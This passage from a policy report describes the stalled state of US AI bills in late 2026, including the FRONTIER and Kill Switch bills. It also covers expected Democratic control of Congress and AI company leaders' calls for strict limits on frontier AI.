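None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills its committees approved over the summer. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee at that time, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

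Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Trump would veto it and Congress was unlikely to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction.

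The companies have become less of an obstacle. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on frontier AI on one day in early December. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills in its last few weeks, they will expire when its term ends on January 3, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
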